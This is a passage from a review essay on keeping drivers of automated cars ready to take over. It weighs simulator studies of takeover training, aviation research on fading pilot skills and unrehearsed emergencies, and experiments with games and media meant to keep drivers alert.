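These are very large differences for 15 minutes of instruction. The presentation included instructions to check mirrors, so an increase in mirror checks is not surprising. Noticing the tailgating car is better evidence, because nobody had mentioned it to the drivers. Even that result might slightly overstate the effect of the training, because five of the 11 CHAT drivers were not doing a secondary task when the warning came, compared with three of the 13 others.

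The groups did not differ significantly in how steadily they kept their lane, how much they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues point out that the training had not taught any handling skills, and with groups this small the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The CHAT drivers also reported feeling more pressed for time, but they knew much more about the traffic around them when they took the wheel. Off-duty training cannot supply that part of readiness directly, but it can apparently teach drivers to gather the information themselves.

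The other choice is whether training should focus on the system's limitations or the driver's responsibility. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, observed that existing training generally teaches people the system's limitations, such as when it may fail. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, used a simulator to compare this approach with training that stressed the driver's responsibility and with no training. Only the responsibility training helped. Wang and colleagues report that the responsibility group also took over sooner than the limitation group, and that lessons on limitations can put new users off the technology.

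This makes sense for driver assistance that someone has to supervise. No list of limitations is complete, and a driver has to recall the right item at the right moment, whereas a driver who feels responsible has a reason to watch the road all the time. The lesson is harder to apply in a Level 3 car, where the driver is allowed to stop watching. The CHAT presentation dealt with this by telling people they could use a phone but should still keep track of the traffic and the journey.

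DeGuzman and Donmez also found an added benefit for events that the training had covered. This is encouraging for course designers, but it suggests that some of what people learn is specific to the training examples.

### Practice can make drivers complacent

Before the CHAT experiment, the same Nottingham laboratory had drivers commute daily for a week in its simulated Level 3 car. Their steering in the first ten seconds after a takeover was poor on the first day and improved over the week. But each day they stayed with their secondary tasks for longer and put less effort into finding out what was happening around them. Shaw and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the drivers were becoming more confident and more complacent.

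These drivers practiced repeatedly, but nothing ever went wrong to show them what they were missing. Practice improved their movements but seems to have weakened their habit of looking. This is a reason to prefer practice in which a careless takeover has visible consequences, or at least draws criticism afterwards.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found something similar among people who use driving automation. Drivers with previous experience of it were almost twice as likely to do something distracting with the system on as when driving by hand. Less experienced drivers were less prone to this but tended to get somewhat drowsy. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so experience isn't necessarily the cause.

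Better practice might weaken the link between trust and slow reactions. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016), in *Fully Automated Driving*, gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice in a simulator. Among drivers given simple practice, those who trusted the automation more were slower to recover control in an emergency, but there was no such correlation among those given elaborate practice. The researchers took this to mean that suitable practice protects people against trusting the car too much. They may be right, but a correlation in one small group and not in another doesn't show that the groups really differ.

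*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, a second experiment by Payre's team with 113 participants, again compared simple with elaborate training, this time with and without a secondary task. The elaborate programme explained the logic of the automation and had people practise specific manoeuvres. According to a later summary, training improved performance, but we can't tell from this result whether the explanation, the practice or both helped.

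### Would the benefits carry over to the road?

All the takeover-training experiments described so far tested people in simulators, and the tests were kind to the training in several ways.

The first is the similarity between training and test. Wang and colleagues familiarised the practice group with the test task, so we should expect that group to do well at it. Sportillo and colleagues ran a better check by using different simulators for training and test. Their drivers trained with a headset or a television and then applied what they had learned in a realistic car body, which is some evidence of transfer. But the warning and the correct response were much the same in training and test. A driver whose own car uses a different chime or button might gain less.

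Drivers in these experiments also knew that a takeover was coming. Wang and colleagues told their drivers what kinds of takeover to expect, then gave them four in a single drive. The Nottingham drivers knew they would have to resume control and leave at the next exit. None of the drivers had spent months in an automated car without having to take over. Because the takeovers were expected and the tests came within hours of the training at most, these experiments cannot show whether the benefit holds in a real surprise or how long it lasts.

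The samples were small and unusual. Wang and colleagues studied new drivers, who have the most to learn about scanning a road, and they acknowledge that experienced drivers might gain less. Most participants in the Nottingham study were staff and postgraduates at the university. The experimenter who ran the Chinese study also knew which training each person had received.

Crashes are more likely to come from the slowest takeovers, such as those of people who have fallen asleep, than from average ones, and we can learn little about these from a group average. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies have left out drivers who failed to respond at all, which makes the averages look better than they should. Experiments with a few dozen alert volunteers cannot show whether training prevents very slow or missed takeovers.

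The effects may still hold outside the laboratory. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, but according to the meta-analysis, simulators may get the direction of an effect right even when the exact times are wrong. People may react more slowly in a simulator because they are in no danger, in which case the measured times would be longer than those on a real road.

Training can also change where people look during ordinary driving in a real car. Wang and colleagues cite a field study of FOCAL, a programme that teaches new drivers not to look away from the road for too long. Trained drivers took their eyes off the road for 2.5 seconds or more in 41.9 percent of the situations tested, compared with 60.2 percent for drivers given placebo training. An experiment on a road or test track would be needed to find out whether training can also improve a takeover after half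 an hour of reading.

For training to work, drivers would also have to take it. Laboratory volunteers do so because they are asked to, but owners can skip it. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) designed a study around this problem in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*. Their participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route and used its partial automation. As the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes it, half could watch a training video while parked and half could play short interactive messages at set points along the way. Nobody told them they had to use either. A similar design, with a takeover some weeks later, would be a fairer test of takeover training than any of the simulator studies.

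### What regulators ask for

No widely agreed standard exists for training people to use driving automation, although the need is large, at least for simpler systems. According to *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), a National Academies guide for organisations that teach drivers about these systems, more than 90 percent of new vehicles in 2021 had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

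In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 carrying three young people was in a fatal crash in Anhui province, China. It had been travelling along a highway at 116 km/h late at night with its driver assistance on (Li, 2025, *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars*). In April, the industry ministry responded by telling carmakers to test these functions rigorously, define their limits clearly and inform buyers accurately (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*). These instructions don't require anyone to practise taking over.

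Wang and colleagues write that China's Ministry of Public Security took a stronger measure in 2025, issuing guidelines that oblige carmakers to provide robust user training for Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Their source is a notice of 26 April 2025 from the China Road Traffic Safety Association, and its title urges caution in using driver assistance. This is weak evidence of a binding duty, so it would be unwise to assume that Chinese carmakers must now train their customers.

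Wang and colleagues also summarise guidance from the US and Britain. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run driver licensing, recommends updating driver education to cover what the systems can and can't do, how to switch them on and off, and the risks of misuse and overreliance. The US road-safety regulator lists consumer education and training among its core safety considerations for automated driving. In 2021 the British transport department suggested training modules in the car, demonstrations at the point of sale, quick guides, online courses and simulators.

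Much of this is explanation of the system and its limits, a kind of teaching that did not help in DeGuzman and Donmez's experiment. A demonstration at the point of sale could do more if buyers made their first takeover there, in a simulator or headset, instead of watching the salesperson do it.

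## How long does practice last, and does it help in emergencies nobody rehearsed?

Most takeover-training experiments test drivers within hours of practice, on situations much like those they practised. Aviation provides a harder test. Airline crews have flown highly automated aircraft for decades and practise emergencies in simulators, but years may pass before they need what they practised.

### Which flying skills fade

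In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well. They had lost much more of their mental skills, such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

Airline pilots don't stop flying, but automation does much of the work for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a route the crew has entered. Each pilot spent about five hours in a simulator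 at NASA's Ames Research Center, beside a second pilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

The 16 pilots flew some stretches with all the automation on, some by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and some by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two said they ever practised flying on basic instruments alone, yet the group did it fairly well. While approaching the airport area that way, they missed one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. With all the automation on, they missed no courses, four speeds and one altitude. The differences were not statistically significant.

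The pilots had more trouble when they combined manual and automatic control. After breaking off a landing, pilots who steered by hand but left the speed to the automatic throttle missed 12 of 32 speed targets. When they controlled both themselves, they missed two. Casner and colleagues had seen hints of this earlier in the flight, and suspected that pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. Pilots may need separate practice at flying with only part of the automation on.

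The pilots then had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, without the flight management computer. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned in the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they evidently remembered how to use the equipment. They went wrong when they had to keep track of their progress and work out what came next. Seven misjudged the point for giving up the landing by at least two nautical miles. Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

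Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The picture closely resembles what Bainbridge called working storage, but these pilots lost track even though they were in control all along.

### Noticing a fault and dealing with it

The researchers also made three sets of instruments go wrong, having secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew about such failures.

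| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Slow altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they had trouble finding the cause and keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime. The false airspeed was the hardest fault because no cockpit display showed the correct speed. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until a stall warning shook the control column, and eight of them set it off between four and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust.

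Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

Daydreaming may explain part of the decline. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the automation on, and 7 percent of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think that following what the computer is doing exercises pilots' navigation skills, and that pilots who don't follow it lose those skills.

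This is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. Someone who daydreams a lot may also have been a poor navigator from the start. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much skill each of them had lost. The argument that skills fade depends partly on the experiment's agreement with the 1971 study, which did test the same people before and after.

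If drivers are like pilots, someone who drove by hand for ten years will probably still be able to steer after a year of automated commuting. The pilots' fine control was a little rusty, but they lost more of the ability to keep track of a changing situation and decide what to do about it, which is the slow part of a takeover. Bainbridge had worried more about the loss of fine control. People who learn to drive in a largely automated car may be worse off. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about hand flying holds only for people who had already mastered it.

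Casner and colleagues recommend practising the mental skills more often, and point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain them. Even a cheap simulator or game with a crude steering wheel could exercise these skills, which fade fastest, provided it makes the player look around and decide what to do.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

A pilot can remember a drill and still fail to use it. Casner, Geven and Williams studied this with 18 working 747 pilots in a simulator in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the pilots faced a stall, wind shear (a sudden change of wind) near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

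All 18 pilots responded correctly when these emergencies came up in the way they knew from training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors, as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reported in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

The pilots knew what to do in each emergency, since they had just done it, but they had not practised recognising which emergency they were in. "People don't just have these recognition skills," Geven said. In a standard drill, the instructor tells pilots which emergency to expect, so they only have to carry out the response.

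Surprise may also have played a part, since a startled pilot can be slow to handle even a problem he recognises. The experiment changed how familiar the emergencies looked and how much the pilots expected them at the same time, so it can't separate the two explanations. Casner's advice to practise emergencies in more than one way, and sometimes without warning, addresses both.

Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is one of the first things pilots learn, but the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 did the opposite when they met an unexpected stall near Clarence Center, New York, in 2009. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* recounts that they pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system, and the aircraft crashed.

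A driver could have the same problem. Suppose someone practises 60 takeovers in a game where a chime always sounds and roadworks always block the lane ahead. They will learn to brake at the chime. That won't help much when the lane markings fade on a bend and the car starts to drift without any warning, or when a lorry is so close behind that braking is the wrong choice.

### Predictable and unpredictable practice

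Researchers in the Netherlands tested varied practice on 20 airline pilots. They set up a simulator to fly like a light aircraft with two propellers, which behaves very differently from an airliner. If one engine fails, the thrust of the other turns and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and ailerons, but below about 80 knots these controls are too weak. Adding power from the working engine then makes the turn and roll worse.

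All the pilots practised 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures, which took about half an hour of flying. Ten knew what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They faced the failures in mixed order, and the wind, timing and affected side varied. After the first run in each pair, they learned what had failed and what they could do about it.

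The pilots then took a test that none of them had practised. During take-off, the right engine slowly lost more than half its power. Later in the flight, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had dealt with each fault before, but never both together, and nobody had taught them how to land in that condition.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
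| Came down somewhere else | 4 | 1 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 | 0 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 20.5 s | 22.0 s |
| How easy the events were to understand (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice, and the two groups did equally well on a separate test of handling the aircraft. During practice, though, the pilots with varied runs were slower to identify what had failed, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the less effective one.

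The usual explanation is that repeating a known failure teaches people to link a cue with a response. If the details change every time, that link is of little use, and learners have to notice what stays the same. Here, that was how power, speed and control affect one another. Mixing the problems also makes learners work out which remedy applies, because the one they used last may be wrong.

The results fit this explanation fairly well, except that varied practice did not make pilots significantly faster at naming either fault in the test. Pilots who had varied practice were better at foreseeing what the fault would do to the aircraft as it slowed for landing, and they kept the power down accordingly. Recognition in this sense includes understanding a situation well enough to predict what will happen, as well as naming it.

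Varied practice helped pilots with a new combination of familiar problems, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gradually read too low, a fault unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. Those with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The tests came soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until the next simulator session.

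### Faults that nobody can simulate

A simulator can only produce faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge added that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave if nobody has seen that fault happen. A simulator might then teach people the wrong response.

She did not think written procedures could fill the gap. They can't cover every possibility, so the operator has to supply whatever is missing. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also thought practice in recognising faults was not enough, because it does not teach people to deal with unknown faults or choose the right correction.

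She wanted operators to build general strategies by practising solving problems with the information they do have. The trainer can use rare events that the trainee doesn't know about. The Dutch pilots with varied practice did something close to this, and their success in the first test supports her view. The second test suggests that a strategy has to be relevant to the problem, because learning how an aircraft flies on one engine did not help much with a faulty airspeed indicator.

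Some habits might apply more widely, such as comparing a suspicious reading with another source before acting on it. When the altimeter failed in the experiment by Casner and colleagues, all five pilots who didn't do this left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did. The habit is therefore useful but not enough on its own. The closest equivalent for a driver is probably the CHAT routine, because it works the same way whatever has gone wrong.

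There is little evidence yet on whether drivers can apply their training to unfamiliar situations. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 people each. The second compared video lessons with training in a real car. After training, participants drove in a simulator through situations that the driver assistance could not handle reliably. Every kind of training improved participants' knowledge of the systems, but none significantly improved their decisions about when to switch them off. Training in a car may have helped most in situations close to those practised, and video may have helped across a wider range, but the researchers consider these findings inconclusive.

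### How long do drivers remember?

Very little research has retested drivers long after takeover training. The closest is Yao's (2021) University of Tsukuba doctoral dissertation, *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Drivers in a simulator learned to calm down when they heard the takeover request, check the traffic carefully, and then take over smoothly. Some did all their training at once, while others had it spread out. Both schedules reduced the largest steering movements after a takeover and helped drivers keep their lane slightly more steadily.

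A week later, drivers had generally kept up their performance, but real takeovers may come many months apart. The pilots in the 1971 study lost a good deal of their skill after four months without practice.

Knowledge about driver assistance also seems to last for a week. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people who had never used such systems either owners' manuals, a clearer summary on a tablet, or practice in a simulator. The simulator group faced eight situations in which the technology can fail, including fog, sharp curves and a motorcycle ahead. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people who read the manuals scored about 64 percent on true-or-false questions before training, 92 percent just after and 89 percent about a week later. Simulator practice gave no significant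 advantage over the tablet at any stage.

Those figures probably overstate how much people remembered. The last quiz came right after a drive of about 37 minutes in a car with the same systems, and an experimenter sat alongside to answer questions. The drive showed how often and for how long people used the assistance, but not how well they would take over. Remembering that a system works poorly in fog is also easier than acting on that knowledge. Similarly, the airline pilots could still tune in a beacon but lost track of where they were.

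Studies of ordinary driving have followed people for longer after simulator training. *Functional Changes and Driving Performance in Older Drivers*, a review, describes an experiment that tested older drivers again after 18 months, both in a simulator and in real traffic. *Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairments Show Less Driving Errors* (Teasdale, Simoneau and colleagues, 2016) found that several simulator sessions reduced mistakes but that the improvement did not last. The participants had impaired memory or thinking, so healthy drivers might retain more.

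A surgical trial is a good model for testing takeovers. In *Variable practice is superior to self-directed training for laparoscopic simulator training*, trainees in keyhole surgery returned after three to five weeks without practice and trained until they were proficient again. This design measures both how much people have forgotten and how much retraining they need. If drivers who had not taken over for six months regained their best performance after one attempt, a short refresher twice a year might be enough, but if they needed ten attempts, monthly sessions would seem more sensible. The test should measure steering separately from looking and choosing, because the pilot studies suggest that these skills fade at different rates.

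### What aviation requires

US rules already reflect some of these differences. As Casner and colleagues described them in 2014, a pilot who had not flown for almost two years could still legally fly by sight, as long as there were no passengers. For flying on instruments, which demands more mental work, the limit was six months.

Airline pilots also return to the simulator regularly, and European airlines normally check them there every six months. These checks have to be standardised, which makes them fair but somewhat predictable, and airlines may organise the training for them in a similar way. The Flight Safety Foundation has noted that crews routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while recent accidents more often involved highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed crews.

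Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give their pilots simulator practice at least once every two years in flying by hand without reliable airspeed, hand-flying instrument departures and arrivals, and recovering from a full stall. European guidance includes surprise and startle in crew training. The airspeed exercise addresses the fault that brought most of Casner's pilots to the edge of a stall. But pilots who know it is on the syllabus will half expect it, so how well it prepares them for a surprise depends largely on whether the instructor varies when and how the fault appears.

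Many airlines also let pilots switch off some of the automation on ordinary flights to stay in practice. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots did this at least sometimes, but they kept the flight director on, which still showed them which way to steer. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, and recommend some flying without the flight director. The equivalent for a driver would be to switch off lane-keeping and cruise control together now and then, in traffic that demands some attention.

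## Does playing a game while the car drives keep the driver ready?

Pilots who want more to do can switch off some of the automation, but a driver in a Level 3 car may prefer to leave it on for the whole journey. Half an hour of sitting idle can cause passive fatigue. A game would give the driver something to do, but it would also take up the eyes, hands and thoughts needed for a takeover. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) notes that secondary tasks make takeovers worse, especially in critical situations, because drivers know less about what is happening on the road.

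Researchers have tested whether games help drivers feel more alert, drive better while playing and respond faster to an emergency afterwards. Most of the benefits they found were in how alert drivers felt and how well they steered. Readiness depends on how drivers respond to the emergency, and a driver who feels more alert does not necessarily respond faster.

The subject of the game also matters, because a game based on the surrounding traffic might help the driver understand that traffic as well as stay awake, while a quiz about films can only do the latter.

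### Trivia, phone calls and text messages

*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports an experiment with 180 students in Cincinnati, run by the group that did the earlier research on passive fatigue. Each student spent 45 minutes in a simulator. For the first 40 minutes, a third of them drove by hand, a third steered while the car controlled its speed, and a third let the car do both. Students in the last two groups also watched for a symbol, which appeared about every ten minutes, and pretended to report a fault when they saw it.

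During two ten-minute periods, some students played a trivia game. They chose a category, such as food or sport, and an experimenter out of sight read out questions and told them whether their answers were right. Other students had a hands-free phone conversation, in which they described a close call they had once had, among other things. The rest did neither. The second period ended at 40 minutes, when everyone had to drive by hand. Two minutes later, a van pulled out slowly in front of them.

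Trivia and conversation both left students less tired, but no less confused or inclined to take things easy. Students who were steering during the first 40 minutes also kept to their lane more steadily if they did either activity. But neither activity made students brake sooner for the van.

Automation, however, clearly affected whether students braked. Of the 60 whose cars had done all the driving, 13 never braked, compared with 10 of those who had only steered and 3 of those who had driven by hand throughout. About two-thirds of all the students hit the van, and playing trivia made no noticeable difference to that either.

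*Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, 2014) reported the same pattern earlier. Trivia and phone calls reduced the distress and loss of engagement that automation caused, and improved driving at the time, but did not speed up the later response. The later paper reuses some data from a conference paper that is evidently this one, so the two results are not independent.

The game had stopped two minutes before the van appeared, so the experiment tested whether the benefit outlasts the game. In a Level 3 car, though, the takeover request would often arrive in the middle of a question, and the quiz that Wolter and Golm proposed for Ford would keep running until the driver had to take over. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that trivia keeps drivers alert after they stop playing, but it didn't test whether someone who is still playing would respond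 faster than someone who has been staring at the road.

Text messages had a different effect. In Matthews's *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, a set of slides comparing the group's experiments, drivers responded faster to a later emergency if they had answered texts while the car drove itself, but more slowly if they had answered texts while driving by hand. This fits the idea of passive fatigue quite well, since an extra task should help people who have too little to do and hinder those who are already busy.

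Texting also made drivers more distressed and less engaged, even though they responded faster. Drivers who played trivia felt better but responded no faster. A game designer who relied on players' reports of how engaged they felt could easily pick the wrong game.

It isn't clear why texts should work better than trivia. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts* also describes an earlier simulator experiment in which a quiz did help. Drivers who read and answered questions on a touchscreen braked sooner for a crashed vehicle than drivers who did a monotonous monitoring task on the same screen, although both groups felt equally sleepy. In both successful cases people read from a screen, whereas the Cincinnati students only listened and talked. The researchers suspect that the form and timing of the task both matter. The touchscreen experiment also compared the quiz with a deliberately dull task,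 and almost any game would look helpful in that comparison.

### Reading and watching films

In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues compared supervising a self-driving car with reading and watching a film, which many people would rather do. Their 48 participants, all Stanford students, each had three automated stretches of eight and a half minutes in a simulator. They read part of a novel on a tablet during one, watched a short animated film during another, and supervised the car during the third. The order varied between participants.

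At the end of each stretch, a voice told the drivers to switch off the automation, and they had five seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. The car handed over control after five seconds whether they had pressed it or not. Soon afterwards, another car cut in or a pedestrian walked into the road.

The researchers counted someone as drowsy if they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds. Hardly anyone was drowsy in the first stretch. By the third, the difference between the activities was very large:

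| Activity in the third stretch | Drowsy | Average time to press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising the car | 13 of 16 | 3.74 s |
| Watching the film | 1 of 16 | 4.77 s |
| Reading | 2 of 16 | 4.72 s |

(The paper's summary gives 27 percent for supervising and 6 percent for the other two activities. It seems to have divided by all 48 participants, which makes supervising look much less soporific than it was.)

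People who were reading or watching a film took about a second longer to press the button, but only in the third stretch. The true delay may have been longer, because the researchers recorded five seconds for anyone who missed the five-second limit. Readers and film-watchers still avoided the car or pedestrian as quickly as supervisors did, and kept as much distance.

This is reassuring about planned handovers, such as the approach to marked roadworks, but much less so about sudden ones. Miller and colleagues point out that five seconds was probably enough for everyone to put down the tablet and turn their attention to driving, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. They expected that using media could impair drivers' responses if the car handed over with little warning.

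The experiment shows that supervising the car is a poor baseline. People are slower to take control when they have been reading than when they have been watching the road, but most of those assigned to watch the road showed signs of drowsiness by the third stretch. Someone who closes their eyes for five seconds at motorway speed travels about 140 metres without seeing anything.

### Turning driving itself into a game

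A game about driving might avoid the trade-off, because the player has to look at the road to score points. Two experiments have tested such games with people driving manually.

Steinberger, Schroeter and Watling, in *From Road Distraction to Safe Driving*, tested CoastMaster, an app on a phone mounted on the windscreen. Its background colour showed whether the driver was below, at or above the speed limit. When a lower limit was coming up, the app challenged the driver to slow down to it in time by coasting, using the pedals as little as possible. A good attempt earned up to three stars.

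The participants were 32 men aged 18 to 25, a group especially prone to boredom and risky driving. Each drove for 16 minutes with the app and 16 minutes without it. They spent 28 percent of the time above the speed limit with the app, compared with 34 percent without it. With the app, they also exceeded the limit by less and slowed down earlier for new limits.

At the end of the last drive, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a school bus during one of the coasting challenges. Drivers with the app took 3.11 seconds to slow to 5 km/h, and drivers without it took 2.57. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it comes from one encounter per driver in two groups of about 16. It is still worth taking seriously, because during the six challenges drivers glanced at the phone briefly 16 times on average and for two seconds or longer about twice, and one said the app had distracted him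 from the pedestrian.

A second explanation from Steinberger and colleagues is that drivers may have hesitated to brake in the emergency because the game rewarded them for staying off the pedals. The neighbourhood driving game described earlier has a similar flaw, since its scoring rewards players for reacting before they look. Both scoring rules are sensible in ordinary play but encourage the wrong response in an emergency.

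The other game was tested on much longer drives. In *Preventing the risks of monotony related fatigue while driving through gamification*, Bier, Emele and colleagues had 31 people drive about 235 km of simulated German motorway on three separate days. They drove once alone, once with the game and once with a passenger who followed a script of small talk, general knowledge and guessing games.

The driving game came on nine times, for about five minutes each time. For one minute, drivers had to hold their lane, their speed or their distance from the car in front as precisely as possible, with feedback on the windscreen. They then answered three spoken questions about their surroundings, such as how far away the next car was. The questions repeated, so players had a reason to watch for the answers in advance. The best player won a €50 voucher.

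Near the end of each drive, a wild boar ran into the lane 120 metres ahead.

| | Alone | With the game | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sleepiness, on a nine-point scale | +2.23 | +1.35 | −0.35 |
| Unintended lane crossings per driver | 54.8 | 42.8 | 38.7 |
| Crashes into the barrier or ditch, all drivers | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Out-of-place road signs recognised, out of 3 | 2.42 | 2.84 | 2.03 |
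| Reaction time to the boar | 1.95 s | 2.04 s | 1.82 s |
| Share who hit the boar | 30% | 37% | 30% |

Talking to a passenger prevented sleepiness better than playing the quiz game did. Drivers with a passenger were slightly less sleepy after two and a half hours on the motorway than at the start. But they recognised the fewest signs, while drivers who played the game recognised the most. Conversation keeps people awake without directing their attention anywhere in particular, whereas players seem to have learned from the game to look around.

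The game and the passenger both improved lane-keeping. Some of the game's effect was expected, because it rewarded people for keeping to their lane during part of the period that the researchers measured. The reduction in crashes just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though it looks large, and the figures suggest that a few drivers had most of the crashes.

None of this showed up in how drivers reacted to the boar. The differences in reaction time and collisions could easily be due to chance, and if anything drivers did worst with the game. Bier and colleagues think the boar may have appeared too late to be informative, since everyone was slow by then. It also appeared at the same point on all three drives, so although they hid the spot in woodland, some drivers may have half expected it by the third day. That would make any effect of the game harder to detect.

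The Cincinnati students, the CoastMaster drivers and the motorway drivers all did something better while they had the extra activity, but none of the three groups responded faster to the emergency. Each experiment included only one kind of emergency, and a modest gain could have gone undetected in all three. The results give little support to the claim that games make drivers noticeably quicker.

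These driving games would also lose most of their content in a Level 3 car. A driver can't compete at holding the lane or coasting to a new speed limit when the car does both. The questions about the surroundings could stay, and they seem to be what made drivers notice more.

### Games built on the traffic

Several designers have tried to build a whole game out of what is around the car. *Pokémon DRIVE* (Schroeter and Steinberger, 2016) proposes using augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real world. The aim is to make drivers of semi-automated cars want to pay attention to the road, instead of nagging them with warnings. The paper is a design argument with an example application, so it provides no evidence that players take over any better.

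Tampere University's *AutoGym* describes a proposal by Krome, Holopainen and Greuter to turn the surrounding traffic into an exercise game. Exercise might well keep a commuter awake, but a takeover experiment would have to test whether a commuter in the middle of it could take the wheel within a few seconds.

Games can control where people look. In *A Gaze Guidance Method in Autonomous Vehicles through Gamification*, Guo, Xie and Kitahara (2025) showed 30 people short videos of driving in New Orleans through a headset that tracked their eyes. In some videos, a translucent red ball marked a pedestrian, a car or a sign. In the game version, the ball grew when the viewer looked at it and vanished after about a second, then a new one appeared elsewhere.

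Viewers looked at the chosen object 8 percent of the time in the plain videos, 35 percent with the ball, and 70 percent with the game. They also understood the scene better after playing. However, everyone saw the videos in the same order, with the game last, so viewers had already practiced following the ball before they played.

It's also unclear how much time a driver should spend looking at the ball. In ordinary traffic, 70 percent is too much for any one thing, and people watching the plain videos may have spent only 8 percent on the ball because they were sensibly scanning everything else. The game would need well-chosen targets that change quickly. The experiment also didn't require anyone to take over a car.

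Guo and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Muguro's team that did measure responses. People in a simulator used a joystick to move a paddle and intercept objects while hazards appeared in the traffic. The players reacted slightly more slowly than people who weren't playing, but their reaction times varied less. If that holds on real roads, the trade-off could be worthwhile, since the slowest responses are the most dangerous.

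### Does attention to the road become a better takeover?

Wintersberger, Rathmayr and Lingler (2023), in *Spot'Em*, tested a game for Level 2 cars in which drivers help the car by pointing out other road users. They expected the game to help drivers monitor the road, stay aware of the situation and crash less often.

The 20 participants looked more intently at the vehicles ahead and braked harder, but the researchers found no measurable improvement in their awareness of the situation or in how well they stepped in when something went wrong. With so few people, the experiment could only have detected a large benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to treat eye movements as proof of readiness, since a driver can score by pointing at a lorry without working out that it is about to change lanes.

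The University of Waterloo's multiplayer games, in which people play with others in nearby cars, also included some takeovers. According to *Researchers bring gaming to autonomous vehicles*, 12 people tried all three games in a virtual-reality simulator. They found the games immersive, were happy to play with strangers, and took about the same time to complete a takeover in each game.

We can infer very little about safety from that result. Twelve people are too few to show that the games are equivalent, and the study compared the games only with each other, so all three could slow drivers down by the same amount. Immersion is good in a game, but it might be a drawback when a driver has to stop playing at once.

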